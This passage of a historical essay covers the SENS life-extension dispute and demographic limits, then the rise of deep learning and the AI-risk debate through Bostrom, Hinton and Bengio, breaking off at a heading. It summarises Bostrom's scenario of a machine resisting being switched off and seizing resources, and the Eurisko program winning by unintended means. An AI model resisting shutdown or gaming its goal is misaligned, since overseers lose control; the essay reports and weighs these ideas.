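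Five teams entered the competition, and three met its terms. *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, by Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues, was the fullest criticism. They objected most strongly to the plan for cancer, which would require several exact deletions in each of trillions of cells. The best methods of the day fell short of this by many orders of magnitude, and they saw no reason to expect gene delivery to improve at a rate like Moore's law. They also argued that the deletions would probably do harm even if they were possible. Mice bred without a working enzyme for rebuilding telomeres lived shorter lives and had more cancers of certain kinds once their telomeres had worn down. De Grey maintained that his plan had always allowed for such side effects. Gene editing has improved greatly since then, but nobody can yet edit every cell in a living body.

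Estep and his eight co-authors also listed 20 signs of pseudoscience in plans for extending life, including an aggressive timetable, promotion through the popular media, support from celebrities and a habit of challenging opponents to prove the plan wrong. Several of these fit Kurzweil too. The authors added that any claim of a cure for ageing must be pseudoscience until someone shows that it works or explains how ageing works. This rule is too broad, because a premature forecast can be honest and open to testing. De Grey, for example, had said exactly which mice would count as success.

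The five judges were well known, but none of them studied ageing:

- Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory
- Anita Goel, the founder of the company Nanobiosym
- Vikram Kumar, a pathologist who had also founded a software company
- Nathan Myhrvold, formerly chief technology officer of Microsoft
- Craig Venter, whose methods had sped up the sequencing of the human genome

*Technology Review* announced in July 2006, in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, that the judges had found no entry that met the standard. They agreed that Estep's entry was the most eloquent, but thought his team had been too quick to call names. They also found many of de Grey's ideas fanciful. Myhrvold, writing for all five judges, put SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas" and said he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were right. Brooks complained that the challengers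 did not understand engineering. Venter thought the challengers had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion, and that its supporters had not made a compelling case for it.

Pontin paid Estep's team the magazine's $10,000 anyway, and they gave it to a charity that funds research on ageing. The Methuselah Foundation kept its half. Its director, David Gobel, called the payment "a perversion of the competition" in Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*. But he was delighted that scientists had at last gone on the record "instead of deriding it behind closed doors".

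Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, rejected the verdict. He objected that nobody on the panel had relevant expertise, and that the judges had ignored evidence that de Grey misrepresented the scientific literature, an accusation all three entries made. His main example was a study of genes that switch back on as mice age. De Grey had said that this change slowed down in older animals. Estep replied that it kept increasing at every age in normal mice and levelled off only in a mutant strain. His reply does not quite settle the point, because the change could keep increasing but at a slower rate. But he was right that people who did not know the literature were poorly placed to check.

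The challenge was a bad way to find out whether SENS would work. Critics had to prove that an untested plan did not deserve discussion, and even Estep thought such a plan extremely difficult to disprove. De Grey's supporters could then present a failure to disprove SENS as a success for it. The judges' written opinion gave them much less support, and it still seems a reasonable view of the evidence in 2006.

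### The fear for the field's reputation

Gerontologists were short of money, which was partly why de Grey's claims alarmed them. Richard Faragher, a gerontologist at Brighton University, complained about him in a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement* in 2006. A British research council had just held an event to present six years of work by dozens of gerontologists. Their findings suggested that medicine could greatly reduce illness and death among older people. The paper sent no reporter, although it had recently run an article headed "Do you want to live to be 800?" Faragher called this "the damage de Grey does to gerontology".

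American scientists also had a political worry. In 2003 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, suggested that research on slowing ageing was ultimately driven by a desire for immortality. Two scientists on the council, Elizabeth Blackburn and Janet Rowley, objected in *Reason as Our Guide* that immortality had no scientific basis and that their requests for changes had gone unheeded. The council's chairman, Leon Kass, also debated the Harvard biologist David Sinclair on the radio. Sinclair tried to reassure him that medicine could extend life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. De Grey, who wanted extreme life extension, agreed with Kass on the facts. He argued that success would lead to more success and that society should prepare for it. This argument was probably unwelcome to biologists who wanted public money for a drug that might add ten healthy years.

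Some of Estep's colleagues privately doubted whether anyone should criticise de Grey in public. They did not believe his claims, but they liked the prize his foundation offered for long-lived mice, and they knew that respectable scientists spoke at his conferences. Estep's team answered that this was the problem, because de Grey's plan had become so closely associated with good research that it was starting to look respectable. De Grey had also drawn publicity while scientists stayed silent. By Pontin's account, the profile of him was the magazine's most widely read story of 2005.

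Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck Institute for Research on Aging in California, raised the same worry in 2024. He told STAT News that talk of unattainable things "sells books" and gets clicks but takes attention away from serious work. ZME Science quoted him in an article about a new study of life expectancy.

Some of de Grey's ideas have since become ordinary biology. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* treats his scheme as one of two leading attempts to fit the many processes of ageing into a single framework, alongside the "hallmarks of aging", which mainstream researchers use widely. Drug researchers are now working on ways to remove harmful cells that fail to die. *Cellular Senescence*, a review of that work, calls it one of the most promising routes to longer life, while noting that many scientists dismiss SENS as science fiction. De Grey deserves some credit for arguing early that repair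 was worth trying. His critics never denied that parts of the plan rested on good science, only that the parts added up to a cure, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

### How fast life expectancy is rising

The demographers' evidence is independent of anyone's opinion of de Grey. Its best-known interpreter, S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois at Chicago, has a bet with the biologist Steven Austad about how long people can live. According to McCann's *Wanna Bet?*, Austad wins if someone reaches 150 by the year 2150 with their mind intact, and Olshansky, who thinks 130 is the limit, wins if nobody does. Each put $150 into a fund, which they hoped would grow to $500 million for the winner's heirs. Without further contributions, that would take a return of about 10% a year for 150 years.

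Austad is an optimist by the standards of his field. Mainebiz reported his estimate that American life expectancy would have to rise from 79 to 103.4 for a single person to reach 150. He thinks this is realistic by 2150, more than a century after Kurzweil's date for a similar figure.

One reason to expect slower gains in life expectancy is that saving an old person adds fewer years than saving a child. If doctors save one newborn in every hundred, and each child saved lives to 80, life expectancy at birth goes up by 0.8 years. If they instead save one 85-year-old in every hundred, and each lives another six years, it goes up by at most 0.06 years. Rich countries have already prevented most early deaths, so further gains have to come from old people, who are usually at risk from several diseases at once.

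Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, checked whether the slowdown had begun. They used official death statistics from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries where people live longest (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), as well as Hong Kong and the United States. From the death rates at each age, they calculated how fast life expectancy had risen and how far those rates would have to fall to raise it further.

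Neuroscience News' *Life Expectancy Growth Slows, Focus Turns to Healthier Aging* reported that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, or less than three months a year. Overall the gains had slowed, and deaths had bunched more closely together in old age. The study concludes that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, in a passage that Farrelly (2024) reprinted in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*. For average life expectancy to reach 110, over 70% of women would have to reach 100.

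These figures measure life expectancy at birth under the death rates of a single year. As de Grey had pointed out in 2004, people usually live longer than that measure suggests, because death rates keep falling during their lives. On present trends, the difference is a few years at most. The pace would have to rise more than fourfold from 0.22 to reach escape velocity, and it has been falling.

Other demographers have questioned how well the slowdown predicts the future. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* points out that parts of northern Italy, Switzerland and Spain are still making steady gains. It also cites the 1960s, when doctors in rich countries had nearly eliminated deaths from infectious disease and many experts thought there was little left to gain. Then treatment and prevention of heart disease improved dramatically, and life expectancy rose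 again. People also outlived several upper limits to human life that researchers had proposed during the twentieth century, often with good arguments.

This is the strongest evidence for the optimists, and it resembles Kurzweil's argument about successive computing technologies. But the advances against heart disease, which were among the largest in the history of medicine, only kept life expectancy rising at roughly its old pace, far slower than a year every year.

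Olshansky's team concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed". Medical Brief quotes them as seeing reason for optimism that a "second longevity revolution" is approaching, through research on slowing ageing. Their statistics describe what happens when doctors treat one disease after another. No treatment that slows ageing was in use between 1990 and 2019, the period they studied, so the statistics cannot rule one out. Neither these statistics nor Kurzweil's curves for computing can be used to predict when such a treatment will arrive.

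### The 2032 forecast

Money is no longer as scarce as it was when Faragher wrote his letter. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, cites industry estimates that about $8.5 billion was invested in longevity in 2024, 85 times what de Grey had asked for each year. Altos Labs has raised about $3 billion, with Jeff Bezos among its backers. Google's parent company owns another firm, Calico, and a third, Retro Biosciences, has ties to OpenAI. Although the $8.5 billion covers far more than attempts to reverse ageing, and investors may all be mistaken, young biologists can now work on ageing without having to defend their choice of field.

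Much of the excitement concerns cell reprogramming, which turns adult cells back towards an earlier state. A cell that goes all the way back loses its specialised function and may form a tumour, so researchers try to stop partway. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of longer lives, reports that the method has extended the remaining lives of old animals. In January 2026 Life Biosciences, a Boston company that Sinclair co-founded, announced that American regulators had cleared a first human trial of partial reprogramming, in patients with damaged optic nerves. Success would show only that the method can help an eye. As Gefen reported in July, most such work is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and often aims at one disease of old age.

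Treating a whole body is much harder. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, whose authors include a specialist in the biology of cancer cells, doubts that reprogramming will let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body's systems are so closely connected that holding back ageing without serious side effects would be extremely difficult.

Leaders of AI companies have given Kurzweil's argument new prominence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, trained as a biophysicist. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, and that the human lifespan might double to about 150. He wrote that escape velocity might follow, though he saw no guarantee that biology would permit it. This doesn't strictly contradict Olshansky, who says that lives will not lengthen radically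 unless someone learns to slow ageing, since Amodei expects AI to help people learn how.

Kurzweil is more definite, saying research already gives people back about four months for each year they live, according to the Ukrainian news report *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (24 Канал, 2026). That is somewhat more than the rise in life expectancy Olshansky's team measured. In his 2024 book he expected "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by around 2030, and in interviews this year he has said 2032. He expects AI to design the drugs and "biological simulators" to show within hours whether they are safe and effective, which now takes years of clinical trials.

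Researchers who responded to the forecast, including sympathetic ones, mostly gave later dates. Olshansky still considers dramatic life extension this century implausible. The Harvard geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. De Grey, whom 28 of his colleagues once accused of ignoring the evidence, now gives about even odds of reaching escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, which makes him more cautious than Kurzweil. His own target has also moved, since his website once held out hope of working treatments for people by 2026.

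The simulators are the weakest step. To trust one, scientists must compare its predictions with what happens to real patients, and ageing is slow. About 2% of 70-year-olds die each year. If a trial gave 1,000 of them a drug that cut the death rate by a tenth, the drug would prevent about two deaths in the first year, far too few to distinguish from chance. Researchers could enrol many more people, wait longer, or measure signs of ageing in the blood and hope that these predict survival. AI might find better signs, but researchers would still have to show that changing them makes people live longer.

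Biologists have become more willing to talk about longer lives, though there is little evidence that AI is the main reason. Interest in the biology of ageing grew quickly in the decade after 2014, mostly because of experiments on animals, and much of that growth came before chatbots made AI famous. In March 2026 the longevity physician Barzilai wrote in *Healthy life extension* that the field's goal is life extension and that researchers should say so openly. Twenty years earlier, many of them had been anxious to deny it. Barzilai runs a longevity consultancy, so he is not a neutral source, but he still wants to see treated mammals live longer before he believes that anyone has changed the course of ageing. Olshansky would prefer the field to aim for more healthy years, as Scientific American reported in *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. He calls continued radical life extension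 an "untested hypothesis". Myhrvold had said something similar about SENS.

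## Deep learning and the turn to risk, 2012 to 2021

Until about 2012, most public argument about superintelligence was about whether to believe Kurzweil. By about 2015, it was mostly about whether superintelligent machines would be dangerous. The focus changed because neural networks, a method that many AI researchers had long neglected, began to work, and because an Oxford philosopher argued that superintelligence was a reason to worry without relying on Kurzweil's growth curves or dates.

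### Neural networks and Google's new director

In autumn 2012, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five best guesses. The Toronto network was wrong about 15% of the time and the runner-up about 26%. The year before, the winning error rate had fallen by only two or three percentage points.

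A neural network is made of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths start out random. Programmers show the network thousands of labelled pictures, and whenever it gets one wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths slightly. The early layers come to respond to edges, later ones to corners and shapes, and the last to whole objects, though nobody has written a rule for what a dog looks like. Hinton had worked on such networks since the 1980s, but computers had been too slow and collections of pictures too small.

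Google had achieved a similar result that June. MIT Technology Review's *Deep Learning* (2013) described a network with more than a billion connections, which a team under Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean trained on images from 10 million YouTube videos. Although the images were unlabelled, one unit came to respond to cats. The system could then sort pictures into 22,000 categories with 16% accuracy, 70% better than earlier methods.

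Researchers were struck by how much of the gain came from scale. Dileep George, who had co-founded a rival AI company, credited computing power with at least 80% of the recent advances. That supported Kurzweil's case against the critics who had expected progress to require a theory of the mind. Some doubted that the progress would last. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, objected that brains learn from sequences, while Google had trained its network only on still pictures.

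In July 2012, Kurzweil met Google's chief executive, Larry Page, to discuss starting a company to build a machine that understood language. Page told him that an independent company would struggle to get enough data and computing power, and suggested he join Google instead. Kurzweil joined in December, and the press was friendly. Popular Science's *Google Hires Ray Kurzweil To Head Its Engineering Lab* (2012) called him "a pretty natural fit", and Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) mentioned his 2029 forecast without mockery. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, praised Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking" in a statement printed by Silicon UK.

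Google's hiring of Kurzweil showed that a very rich company did not find his goal embarrassing, but unlike the ImageNet result, it gave researchers no evidence about a method. His job was fairly modest: to help computers understand language well enough to improve search. He planned to represent the meaning of sentences as graphs and to draw on Google's catalogue of 700 million people, places and things. The programs that later became good at language learned mainly by predicting text, without graphs of meaning like the ones he planned.

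### Bostrom drops the dates

Nick Bostrom came from the same movement as Kurzweil. He joined a transhumanist discussion group in 1996, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association a year later, and has paid a company in Arizona to freeze his body when he dies. In 2005 he founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But he said in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile by Khatchadourian (2015), that his subject had traditionally "been occupied by cranks".

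Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that if people build a machine as capable as an ordinary person, it may soon become far more capable than anyone. The brains of a dull person and a genius are almost identical, so the step between them may be small. Such a machine could have any goal, however trivial. Whatever the goal, gathering resources, inventing technology and preventing people from switching it off would help the machine achieve it. It could therefore harm people without hating them, much as people harm ants. Bostrom feared that learning to control the machine would take longer than building it, so he wanted work on control to begin early.

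One of his examples, a program called Eurisko, was real. In 1981 it competed in a national tournament of a naval war game. After 10,000 practice battles, it had arrived at a fleet of thousands of small ships that could not move, most of them meant to be destroyed, and it won easily. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko shows that even a program far from superintelligent can achieve exactly the goal it was given by means its designers would not have chosen.

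The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Bill Gates recommended it, and Fisher and Severini also count Sam Altman and the investor Peter Thiel among its admirers. The moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit considered it important. The policy researcher Brundage reviewed it respectfully in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), published in the journal *Futures*. Even Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), which rejects the book's pessimism, says it did more than any other to move worries about AI from "silly" to "serious".

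Bostrom's manner helped his ideas get a better reception. Kurzweil had defended nearly all his forecasts, whereas Bostrom wrote that many of his points were "probably wrong" and that he did not know which. He also left out dates, which gave critics less to ridicule or check.

He still needed a reason to think the subject urgent. Fisher and Severini point out that he rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments about timing and relied on surveys of experts, who in his own poll gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. They argue that many of those experts had probably absorbed the same ideas about the singularity, so he was still relying on Kurzweil's assumptions, but the use of a respectable method made this harder to see. This is a fair criticism of the timing, but it weakens the rest of the book less, because a machine that nobody can control would be as dangerous in 2150 as in 2050.

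Bostrom's case depends more on two other ideas he took from the older tradition. The first was Good's intelligence explosion. Khatchadourian objected that no programmer had ever written code that could substantially improve itself. The second was the promised paradise. Bostrom calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds, cutting the risk of extinction by a minute fraction is worth more than billions of present lives. With stakes that large, almost any probability justifies almost any effort, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation. But a sizeable risk to people now alive deserves attention even without it.

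### Hawking, Musk and Puerto Rico

The best-known warning of 2014 came out before Bostrom's book. On 1 May the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues, prompted by a new Johnny Depp film about mind uploading, published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in *The Independent* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They thought success in building AI would be the biggest event in history and might also be the last. Kurzweil's website reported the article.

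Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists whose fame brought attention but not evidence. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, however, had written the AI textbook with Norvig. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were already on the advisory board of a Cambridge centre that studied risks of human extinction (Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014).

Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he compared building it to summoning a demon. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a line that the Financial Times' *Artificial intelligence* later quoted beside Musk's. When Lev-Ram (2017) asked Kurzweil about Musk in an interview for *Why Futurist Ray Kurzweil Isn’t Worried About Technology Stealing Your Job*, he agreed that AI, like biotechnology and nanotechnology, might threaten human existence,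 but said that technology had historically helped people more than it hurt them. He had given Bill Joy much the same answer in 2000.

In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, lawyers and people who worried about superintelligence. Someone advised Tegmark to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The meeting produced an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave $10 million for such research, and academics applied for the money.

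Bart Selman, co-chair of the AAAI panel that met at Asilomar in 2009, described the very different mood there as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". David McAllester, a panel member, already disagreed. He told Khatchadourian that being 99% certain of safety for fifty years "feels like hubris to me".

Advances in AI repeatedly surprised the researchers between the two meetings. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least twenty years to describe the content of a picture. A month later Google showed a network that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand them, then conceded that human intelligence might be the same thing. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, a member of the 2009 panel, had wondered whether intelligence was a couple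 of dozen general methods or a million separate tricks, in which case human-level AI was very far away. But vision had turned out not to need a million tricks, and he no longer felt that there were "gaping holes".

The letter is limited evidence of alarm, since a researcher who cared only about driverless cars could sign it. Most of the field was still concerned with privacy, unemployment and weapons, and Bostrom feared that these would draw attention away from longer-term questions. Hinton thought the danger was real. He doubted that less intelligent things could control more intelligent ones, and expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. But he thought human-level AI would arrive "no sooner than 2070". He told Bostrom that he continued the research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

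### The pushback

Much of the reply was abuse. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected dozens of examples, including "technopanic", "crypto-religious" and "AI weenies". He also took a side, comparing some of the critics to people who deny climate change. The comparison is unfair, because climate scientists have a century of measurements, whereas nobody, as he acknowledged, could test a superintelligence that did not exist. Several of the insults, however, had an argument behind them.

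Andrew Ng, who had helped to lead the cat experiment and had sat on the 2009 panel, said he did not worry about evil machines for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people cannot usefully solve a problem whose details they do not know, and that trying to do so takes time from the problems they already have. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", but he told Khatchadourian that the disagreement was mostly about timing. He thought most computer scientists would accept a prediction of human-level AI in a million years, but he wanted evidence that it was close.

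Russell answered that a better comparison would be a project to move everyone to Mars with no plan for what they would breathe. He also told AI researchers about the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Experts can dismiss a technology that is near, but they can also expect one too soon, as in John Holland's example of fusion power. Russell's Mars reply is stronger because companies were already spending billions of dollars to reach the goal.

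In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, among them Musk and Hawking. The foundation argued that frightening stories would turn voters and politicians against useful research. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, condemned the award as an attempt to make the whole debate illegitimate. The label fit Musk poorly, since he had co-founded OpenAI with Altman a month earlier, partly because he feared what other companies might build. Funding for AI kept growing, and some of it now came from people who were among the most worried about the technology.

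Rodney Brooks, the AI researcher who had helped judge Aubrey de Grey's plan, wrote in 2014 that malevolent AI was not worth worrying about for a few hundred years. In a 2017 essay he argued that people were misled because they inferred an AI system's general competence from its performance on one task. When a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, listeners can assume that the person also knows what shape a frisbee is and whether anyone could eat it. A captioning program of the time could describe the photograph but could not answer those questions. Brooks was right about those programs, but he offered the gap as a reason to expect slow progress, and within a few years language models could answer such questions easily.

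Kevin Kelly, who had taken part in the Stanford symposium of 2000, attacked the idea of superintelligence in a *Wired* essay of 2017. He argued that intelligence is not one quantity that a machine could have more of. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator does sums better than a mathematician, but neither can be ranked above or below a person on a single scale. He added that thinking alone does not cure diseases, because someone has to run experiments, which take time. This second point is a good objection to Kurzweil's predicted dates for medical advances. The first is less reassuring, since a machine that surpassed people at programming, persuasion and engineering could be dangerous even if it lacked other abilities.

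The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the case against Bostrom humorously in a 2016 talk, from which Yampolskiy took the phrase "AI weenies" and much else. Cegłowski asked how Hawking would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking was much cleverer than the cat, but that gave him no power over it. The example shows that intelligence does not automatically bring control, but not that the cat is safe, because cats as a species live largely on human terms. Bostrom made the same point about gorillas. Cegłowski also argued that people should distrust an idea that flatters clever programmers by making them the saviours of the world. This is sensible advice for programmers, but the idea's appeal to them has no bearing on what the machines will do.

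Jaron Lanier dismissed the dispute more completely. He told Khatchadourian that the argument was "really about religion" and that even calling it a debate was a mistake. Edge had published *The Myth Of AI*, his response to worries like Bostrom's, in November 2014.

Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected more specifically that every such story of doom depends on a long series of conditions and fails if any one of them isn't met. With five independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all five happen is about 33%. This is a useful correction for anyone who treats the outcome as certain, but a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would still be terrifying, and there may be more than one route to it.

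### Hofstadter at Google

In May 2014 Douglas Hofstadter told about twenty Google engineers that he was "terrified". Several of them had gone into AI because of his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. His former student Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, attended the meeting and described it in her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

Hofstadter worried less about robots taking over than about creativity turning out to be a bag of tricks that a small chip could perform. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and after Deep Blue he admitted that he had been "dead wrong". He was far more upset by EMI, a program that recombined patterns from a composer's work and had written a mazurka in the style of Chopin. When he had a pianist play it at the Eastman School of Music beside a little-known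 mazurka by Chopin, many of the faculty took the program's piece for the real one.

Hofstadter was also troubled by Kurzweil and by Google's decision to hire him. He was still very sceptical of the singularity, but he thought that "maybe their timescale is off, but maybe they're right", in which case people would be "relics". Mitchell remembered the engineers at the meeting looking baffled. Several expected human-level AI within thirty years and saw nothing frightening in it. She had thought it more than a century away and had found Kurzweil's books largely ridiculous, but the meeting made her re-examine her views. In her book she remained doubtful about the field's prospects, and a reviewer for Skeptic called it the most intelligent book on the subject.

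In public Hofstadter sounded much calmer. In 2018 he published an essay in *The Atlantic* about how little Google's translation program understood, and he did not describe the full extent of his fear in an interview until 2023. His fear is poor evidence about machines, but it shows that a list of public sceptics from these years can be misleading, because some of them both doubted the forecasts and were frightened by them.

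### AlphaGo and GPT-3

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 for a reported half a billion dollars, first impressed specialists with a program that played old Atari games. The program received no instructions except to improve its score. It beat every earlier program at six of the seven games and played three of them better than people.

In March 2016 the company's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Holland had said at Stanford that faster computers alone would not master Go, and in a sense he was right, because AlphaGo also relied on learning. One of its networks learned from human games which moves looked promising, another learned to judge who was winning, and the program improved by playing against itself. But it did not need the theory of intelligence that Holland thought had to come first. Even Bostrom had been too cautious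 when he wrote in 2014 that, at the current rate of progress, a program might beat the world champion in about a decade.

The match moved opinion most in East Asia, where Go is a serious national pursuit and tens of millions of people watched. South Korea's government announced a large programme of AI research within days, and China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many researchers also moved their forecasts of later advances to earlier dates. The well-known critics did not change their minds. Cegłowski's talk and the essays by Kelly and Brooks all came after AlphaGo's victory, and these critics could reasonably regard its ability at Go as one more narrow skill.

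GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was harder to describe as narrow. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. It had 175 billion adjustable numbers, over a hundred times as many as the model before it. It could often translate sentences, write poems or produce simple computer code after being shown two or three examples, without separate training for each task.

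David Chalmers, who in 2010 had thought human-level AI unlikely within three decades, now saw hints of general intelligence in GPT-3. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. When they gave it a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 added that the drinker was now dead. Altman himself said the hype was "way too much". In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such programs "stochastic parrots". They warned about bias, energy use and the power of the companies that owned the programs, rather than superintelligence.

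Some researchers and forecasters cared more about the trend than about GPT-3's mistakes. OpenAI had mostly made the network bigger, with little change to its design, and the larger network had gained abilities that nobody had programmed. If that continued, they thought, human-level AI might require more money and computers rather than a new idea. Few people outside the field followed this argument or could try the program. OpenAI offered GPT-3 mainly to software developers and kept a waiting list until November 2021.

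## Language models and changed minds, 2022 to 2026

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use free on the web. It ran on a successor to GPT-3, and a more capable model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. People who had argued about thinking machines for decades could now test a chatbot themselves. Within months several well-known doubters publicly changed their minds. They came to believe, as Kurzweil had long predicted, that machines would soon surpass people, but they did not share his delight at the prospect.

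### Hofstadter

Douglas Hofstadter told Google's engineers in 2014 that he was terrified, and he explained why at length in *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim. He had learned to program at 15, around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. To him, AI meant getting rigid machines to behave fluidly. He expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and he never imagined that one would overtake it.

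Deep Blue, AlphaGo and translation programs had each shaken this belief. ChatGPT shook it more because it met Hofstadter's own standard for meaning. In the mid-1960s he had written a program that strung words into random grammatical sentences, and wondered why his own words had meaning and the program's didn't. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. Unlike his program's words, ChatGPT's mostly did this, so he felt obliged to grant that they had meaning, and therefore that there were ideas behind them, then thinking, then some degree of consciousness. He called this a "slippery slope" and said nobody knew how far down it machines had already gone.

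John Searle would have rejected the first step. The last step is the hardest to defend, because people can check whether a program's words fit the facts but not whether it feels anything. Hofstadter's forecast does not depend on the last step. If machines become far more capable than people, they will eclipse people whether or not they are conscious.

Programs like ChatGPT baffled him because signals pass through their networks in one direction, and he had thought that deep thinking required loops. He concluded that he had been naive, and that the mind might be simpler than he had supposed when he wrote his books. But a chatbot differs less from a looping network than he suggested, because each word it produces is fed back in before it generates the next, which forms a kind of loop.

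Hofstadter did not think machines were already smarter than people. He had just seen ChatGPT give a false proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. He would not name a date for when machines would surpass people, because part of him thought five years and part of him thought twenty. He was also unsure whether AI would destroy humanity or only make it insignificant. His fear did not come from admiring GPT-4's prose. In an *Atlantic* essay in July 2023, he was scathing about a passage it had written in his voice.

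Hofstadter was still frightened two years later. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (Horgan, 2025), he compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and pushes harder on the accelerator. He called a singularity "very possible". Around 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", asking whether our machine descendants would count as "us". A few years later he changed the date in the title to 2093, and he now wondered whether to change it again, to 2033.

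### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, partly so that he could speak freely. He had thought for years that superintelligence was dangerous, but DW quoted him as saying he had believed it was "30 to 50 years or even longer" away. He told an interviewer, "I have suddenly switched my views" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Hinton's reasons concerned how networks learn. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, reported his argument that language models have far fewer connections than a brain yet know about a thousand times as much as any one person. Copies of a model running on different machines can also share what they learn at once, whereas a physicist has to teach quantum mechanics slowly, to one class after another. At Stanford in 2000, Kurzweil had made the same point about copying, but presented it as good news.

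Hinton also argued that digital minds are immortal. If the hardware running one breaks, someone can load the same numbers onto another machine and the mind carries on. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," he said. A brain has no such list of numbers to copy, a problem that mind uploading would have to overcome.

He had no remedy. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI, but naive to expect companies and countries to stop while they were competing. He did not accuse Google of doing anything wrong.

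Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the dangers of superhuman AI before publication and accepted its reasoning, but still thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". By his own account, his reaction to ChatGPT was gradual, though TIME described it as "visceral". He wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but after a month or two was more impressed by how rarely it failed. He concluded that the best systems had more or less passed the Turing test.

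GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better than earlier models, probably because of more computing and training rather than any new principle. Bengio had spent years trying to get networks to reason deliberately, and had argued in his papers that they lacked necessary ingredients. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

Like Hinton, he thought that machines which matched people would quickly surpass them, because machines communicate much faster. Speech carries about 39 bits a second. GPT-3 consists of 175 billion 16-bit numbers, which would take about 2,300 years to read aloud at that rate. A fast network connection can copy them in five minutes. This makes a strong case that a human-level machine would have advantages no human has, but it does not show how soon anyone will build one.

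Bengio kept more of his doubts than the headlines suggested. He denied telling the BBC that he felt "lost". He thought certainty about doom was as unscientific as ridiculing the idea, and he asked people on both sides, himself included, to look for the motives behind their opinions. LeCun, who had seen the same evidence and knew the methods as well, thought the fear of extinction was absurd.

### The extinction statement

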